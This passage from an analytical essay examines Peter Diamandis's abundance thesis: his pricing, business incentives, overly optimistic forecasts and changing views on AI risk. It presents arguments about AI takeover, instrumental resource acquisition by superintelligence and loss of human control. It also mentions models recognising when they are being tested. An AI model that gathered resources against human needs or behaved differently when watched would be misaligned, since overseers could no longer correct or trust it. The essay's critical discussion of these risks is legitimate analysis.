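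Prices have risen steadily. Abundance360 (2023) listed them in a brochure, and Singularity University's *Abundance Summit 2025* listed those for 2025. Abundance360 advertised higher prices in December 2025, and its *Abundance Application* lists those for 2026–27.

| Prices for | Online | In person | Patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10,000 | $22,500 | $40,000 |
| 2025 | $10,000 | $23,500 | $45,000 |
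| December 2025 | $11,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 2026–27 | $12,500 | $27,500 | $55,000 |

The top price has risen 37.5% since 2023, and there is a waiting list. Patrons get front-row seats, private lunches with the speakers and "direct access to Peter". The university has also sold a much cheaper library of recorded summit sessions for $995 a year. Its online courses, including one taught by Diamandis, start at $449.

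This is roughly what an economist would expect. A recorded talk costs almost nothing to copy, so demonetization can lower its price a long way. It doesn't do the same for lunch with the speaker, which is scarce and becomes more expensive as more people want it.

The university's other business in 2026 is also aimed largely at people with money or senior jobs. Singularity University offers leaders a five-day executive programme in Silicon Valley and custom courses for companies, and partners hold summits in other countries. It remains a private company with outside investors, including Boeing, which helped lead a $32 million investment in 2018. The university's chairman, Erik Anderson, became chief executive in January 2023, according to Singularity University, and Aaron Vaccaro is its president.

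### Does selling optimism bias the message?

Diamandis has several financial reasons to want people to believe in abundance. Besides the courses and memberships, he has BOLD Capital Partners, a $250 million venture fund he co-founded to invest in exponential technologies, according to the university's biography of him. All three would suffer if customers and investors lost confidence in those technologies.

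The businesses also support one another. In *Peter Diamandis*, an interview with the longevity news site Lifespan.io, he described examining about 500 companies a year through his venture fund, the XPRIZE and other channels. He picks the best 50 and runs trips on which paying investors can visit them. In 2026 Abundance360's *Private briefing* promised to help viewers benefit "personally and financially" from a $38 trillion market in longer, healthier lives. The 2012 pyramid was concerned with people dying of treatable diseases, few of whom are potential customers for such a briefing.

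Diamandis is open about all of this and argues that profit and benefit go together. Abundance360 lists among its beliefs that one can "create wealth while at the same time uplifting humanity". The university responded similarly to press criticism in February 2018. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) wrote as chief executive that its mission and focus on impact remained the highest priority, "in addition to building a sustainable organization". He also confirmed that the university had postponed its student programme to redesign it, and that 14 staff had left.

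The defence has some merit. A person who sincerely expects solar power or gene therapy to succeed would naturally invest in it. The university has also included critics. Wadhwa published his review while working there, and past summit speakers include Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media companies.

But someone who sincerely believes a forecast can still be biased, choosing the examples that support it and forgetting the ones that failed. A better test of bias is whether the errors lean in one direction, and several of Diamandis's were too optimistic. In the 2015 video, he said that an average $1,000 computer would perform ten thousand trillion calculations a second by 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a graphics card that fit that budget in 2023, performed about 15 trillion. His figure was more than 600 times too high, or about 40 times if one counts the less precise arithmetic that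 AI programs can use. The prediction that most of humanity would be online by the end of 2013 was also too optimistic, as was the ten-year deadline for the start-ups.

These missed forecasts can't establish that money caused Diamandis's optimism, which he may well have held before he had anything to sell, but they do give customers reason to allow for that optimism when they use his forecasts. A founder who believes in ten bold projects can still come out ahead if one of them pays for the rest, but a health ministry that plans its water supply around the same forecasts has to deal with the nine that fail.

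## What the thesis says about AI, and what critics answer

In *Abundance* (2012), artificial intelligence is one exponential technology among several. The sixth chapter covers it alongside biotechnology, sensor networks, robotics, 3D printing, medicine and nanotechnology. Diamandis begins the pages on AI by describing a July 2010 ride through Stanford University in Junior, a self-driving Volkswagen Passat equipped with lasers, radar and cameras. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's work on self-driving cars, hoped such systems would prevent many of the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths. Diamandis and Kotler also expected AI to diagnose patients, help teach children and manage electricity grids. These uses would all serve needs in the abundance pyramid, and none obviously requires a machine as intelligent as a person.

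Diamandis and Kotler called the arrival of human-level AI hard to predict and warned that faster chips alone might not produce it. They were bolder in the previous chapter, where they followed Kurzweil and projected from Moore's law that an ordinary $1,000 laptop would match the brain's computing speed in under 15 years. That required a 100,000-fold increase, from 100 billion calculations a second to 10 million billion. This takes about 17 doublings, or 33 years at one doubling every two years. In 2015 Diamandis predicted that laptops would reach the same speed by 2023, which was far too high. AI became very capable anyway, but in data centres that cost billions of dollars rather than on laptops.

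### Dangers in the 2012 appendix

Diamandis deals with the risks in an appendix, "Dangers of the Exponentials", which he admits is too short for the subject. He begins with Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, who argued in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened the human species. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. Diamandis agrees with him about the danger but thinks this is the wrong remedy.

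He then discusses bioterrorism, cybercrime and the loss of jobs to robots and AI, the three near-term dangers that usually ranked highest in his annual workshops at Singularity University. He discusses AI mostly in connection with jobs. He expected robots to restock shelves at Costco and cook hamburgers at McDonald's in less than a decade, which was too early. For reassurance, he points to farming, whose share of American workers fell from 90% in 1862 to under 2% by 2012 as people moved into more skilled work. If that shift stopped, he thought people might retrain, live well without jobs, or enhance their minds and bodies with technology.

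Loss of control over AI gets a few sentences. Philip Rosedale, who created the virtual world Second Life, mentions the fear that machines smarter than us might enslave us. He finds it hard to imagine what work they would want from people, and thinks it more likely that our lives would go on much as before. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of slavery, but it doesn't address the worry that machines might harm people precisely because they had no use for them.

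Diamandis's general remedy is more technology, such as sensors that detect viruses and software that repairs its own security holes. He argues that bans fail because research moves abroad, as he says stem-cell research did when George W. Bush restricted it in the United States. That is a good argument against a ban in one country, but it leaves open whether several countries could agree on a shared ban.

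*Bold* (2015) presents AI to founders as one of five technologies to build a company on, emphasizing expertise that a small firm can hire cheaply. AI was one of eight subjects in Singularity University's original curriculum.

### The sale of the Singularity Summit

In December 2012 the university bought the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that had studied self-improving AI since 2000. Kurzweil had helped to found both the conference and the university. The university planned to widen the programme to energy, medicine, biotechnology and design (Singularity University, 2012).

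In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", meaning researchers working on what is now called alignment. The institute also gave up its name to avoid confusion with the university. The next month, it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, along with "a singular focus on research" (MIRI, 2013).

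The parting was friendly, and the Singularity Institute agreed to help produce some later conferences. But the two organisations understood AI differently. In its newsletter, the institute warned that advanced AI might displace human civilisation as a side effect of using up carbon, oxygen or physical space. The appendix Diamandis had published ten months earlier did not include this scenario.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, had explained part of the disagreement in an essay for MIRI (2007). He distinguished several ideas called "the Singularity". Kurzweil's was accelerating change, the idea that technology follows smooth exponential curves, so the rough timing of each advance is predictable. Yudkowsky's own was the intelligence explosion. Once machines can improve machine intelligence, each improvement may lead to more than one further improvement of similar size, and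 progress then stops following the old curve. He pointed out that the strong versions contradict each other, because one cannot extrapolate Moore's law to 2099 if smarter-than-human machines take over the research before then.

A fast-improving machine with good goals could deliver abundance sooner, so the speed of progress alone doesn't make AI dangerous. The institute added the concern that the goals might be wrong, which can't be inferred from a price curve.

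### From one technology among many to the main one

AI has become central to the abundance thesis in *We Are as Gods* (2026). Diamandis and Kotler call AI and robotics "two of the central technologies fueling today's age of abundance", and they open the book with promises from people who sell AI or invest in it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, expects abundance "in education, healthcare, and opportunity for everyone". Sam Altman of OpenAI says superintelligence could "massively increase abundance and prosperity". Huang's version is fairly close to the 2012 pyramid, while Altman's is about total wealth, which can grow a great deal without reaching the poorest people.

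Elon Musk has predicted that money will not matter in 2036. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, also quoted at the front of the book, thought this could come true, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

One of the book's nine chapters is about the dark side of abundance, but in the opening chapter Diamandis and Kotler treat alarm about AI mainly as a symptom of how the brain handles change. They mention headlines about AI's threat to "our very survival" alongside fears that video games will rot our minds.

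Diamandis (2026) took the danger more seriously in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, a newsletter dated 30 November. He wrote that what the leading labs build and release over the next 18 months will probably shape the century. He asked them to pace their progress, test one another's models and publish how much computing power they devote to alignment.

The proposal for pacing comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who on 22 November published OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text and suggested that every lab track the same number. The labs would then agree on limits not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. This differs considerably from Diamandis's position in 2012, when he argued against restricting dangerous technologies. His objection applies here too, since a lab that stays outside the agreement could ignore the limits.

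Musk proposed cross-testing, in which competitors would examine each new model before its release. They have a motive to find flaws, but also to exaggerate them and delay a rival's product, so a neutral party would probably have to settle disputes.

Publishing the share of computing power is the easiest of these measures to carry out, and there is already a good reason to want it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, then disbanded the team within a year. Quarterly figures would have let outsiders see whether the company was keeping its promise.

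### Diamandis's replies to Harari

Diamandis wrote the newsletter after watching a debate between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. He disputes three of Harari's arguments.

Harari says AI labs are betting that they can create gods and keep them as slaves, but "if they are really gods, they will not remain your slaves". Diamandis calls this a false choice. He argues that a superintelligence could have its own interests and still support people, as a mother looks after an infant who understands far less than she does. He takes the comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

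Diamandis is right that this is possible, but Harari's argument was about what is likely. Evolution led mothers to care for their infants, and developers would have to produce something similar in AI systems through training. When Hinton proposed the idea in 2025, he offered it as a goal for researchers and said it wasn't clear to him how to achieve it.

**Abundance for AI or for people.** Harari also suggests that abundance may come to AI or to humanity, but not both. Diamandis replies that an AI that wants more energy "has every reason to help us build fusion", solar power in space and asteroid mines. The same inventions would make food, water and health care cheaper for everyone.

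But needing energy gives an AI a reason to build power stations, not to share the electricity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources, because energy and materials help with nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a use for all the metal and power it could get, including what people need to live, even if it wasn't hostile to them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and think it makes human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods.

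Trade could change this for a while, because an AI that depends on people to make its chips and repair its power lines has a reason to offer them something in return. That reason weakens as robots learn to do the same work. People already worry about a milder form of the competition. When Diamandis asked his followers about trust in August 2026, the replies included a fear of "communities drained of water and filled with noise".

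Diamandis could answer that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sharing. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with access to space could leave us all of that light and use the rest. It would still have to care about people at least slightly, and its first mines and power stations would presumably be on Earth.

None of this shows that AI systems will pursue a goal so single-mindedly. Developers may manage to build systems that share because they value human welfare. Diamandis ends his reply by saying "humanity must write the objective functions", the goals that AI systems work towards. This is a much better argument than the one about energy, but it makes shared abundance depend on solving alignment first.

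Harari thinks that in the long run people probably can't control something far more intelligent than themselves. Diamandis answers "Maybe" and adds that control alone was never the goal. He says the priority should be alignment, "measured and maximized ahead of everything else".

Diamandis concedes most of Harari's point here. If people will eventually lose control, alignment has to work before then, because afterwards they may be unable to correct a mistake. Yet Diamandis reports that no agreed independent measure of alignment exists, and he cites the Future of Life Institute's safety index for summer 2026, in which the best company received a C+. Even a good benchmark could only record how a model behaves in a test, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Together with his 18 months, these views support stricter limits than the word "pacing" suggests.

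### Whether fear leads to disaster

The newsletter's other main claim is that fear of AI is itself dangerous. Diamandis cites the Yale neuroscientist Amy Arnsten, who found that stress chemicals weaken the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain we use for planning. He also says that civilisations steer towards the dystopias they fixate on, just as motorcyclists tend to steer towards whatever they stare at.

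Arnsten's research is about individual brains under stress. A legislature that spends a year on a safety law is in a different situation, even if fear prompted it to start. The motorcyclist has to notice the pothole to steer around it. Alarm also helped bring about the laws that cut the pollution in the acid rain case from Diamandis and Kotler's own 2012 book, *Abundance*.

Fear of a competitor can do harm. In the late 1950s, Americans worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist, and the worry helped speed up the arms race. An AI lab afraid of coming second has a similar reason to skimp on safety tests. Diamandis's claim is more plausible about this sort of fear than about fear of the technology.

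It also matters whether the fear is accurate. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the previous ten days of public discussion "absurd and irresponsible". These views are compatible, and Diamandis comes close to holding both. In August he wrote that the public was "not wrong" to distrust technology companies.

### Who controls the technology

The Kirkus reviewer of *We Are as Gods* thought the book left out the question of who controls the technology. The opening chapter gives the complaint some support. Diamandis and Kotler list facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield AI that can "identify and engage threats at machine speed" among modern "miracles", though the people these technologies are used against might disagree.

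Even if alignment succeeds, an AI that does exactly what its owners intend may serve only its owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list AI takeover, the concentration of power, and abundance itself as separate challenges for this century. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

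Diamandis's proposed goal for AI is to provide food, water, energy, health care and education to everyone on Earth. This goal leaves out shelter, communications and freedom, which were in the 2012 pyramid. Freedom is the most serious omission, since a government or company could meet all five needs and still give people no say in how they live.

The futurist David Wood shares Diamandis's hope of abundance, and the two men disagree very little about what the technology could do. But in his book *Sustainable Superabundance*, Wood makes abundance conditional on people coordinating to manage the risks. In one chapter, Transpolitica's *Towards abundant creativity*, he warns that intelligent machines could malfunction catastrophically, and that the full danger may be hard to see in advance.

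The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding of the world brings "ever more power to both improve and damage" it. An optimist therefore has to explain where enough safety will come from. Demonetization, the fall in prices that Diamandis celebrates, can make this harder. His 2012 appendix notes that anyone who could afford a used car could buy machines for reading and making DNA, while the genetic sequences of Ebola and the 1918 flu were available online. The tools for making a weapon had therefore become cheaper along with the tools for making a vaccine.

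### Cheaper AI and the cost of living

AI fits the thesis fairly well. Most people with a phone and an internet connection can use a capable chatbot for free, though the company that provides it pays for the computing. A family that gets good medical advice this way may be much better off. But advice is only part of what the family needs. Cheap AI might help a health worker recognise a child's pneumonia, but somebody still has to deliver the antibiotics.

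Diamandis now says the benefits are uneven. In *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People* (2026), he contrasted a 22-year-old biology graduate who had applied for 511 jobs with a 27-year-old engineer at Cisco. The engineer has a team of two, unlimited use of AI and 24 months to rewrite 98% of the company's old software. Diamandis worries that companies are "automating the bottom rungs of the career ladder" before anyone knows how beginners will climb it. This is a problem for his farming example, in which workers who lost simple jobs could train for better ones.

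Two people's experiences can't show what is happening to employment overall. *Young people should be optimistic about AI* (Burgess, 2026) cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs and destroyed 200,000. Both accounts may be true, because the total number of jobs can rise while beginners find it harder to get hired.

If wages shrink, people will need some other way to pay for goods that are cheap but not free. Diamandis now hopes ownership will provide it. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) added up Musk's gift of SpaceX shares to American children and a public fund that Anthropic plans to endow with its own stock, which together came to about two days of the country's pay.
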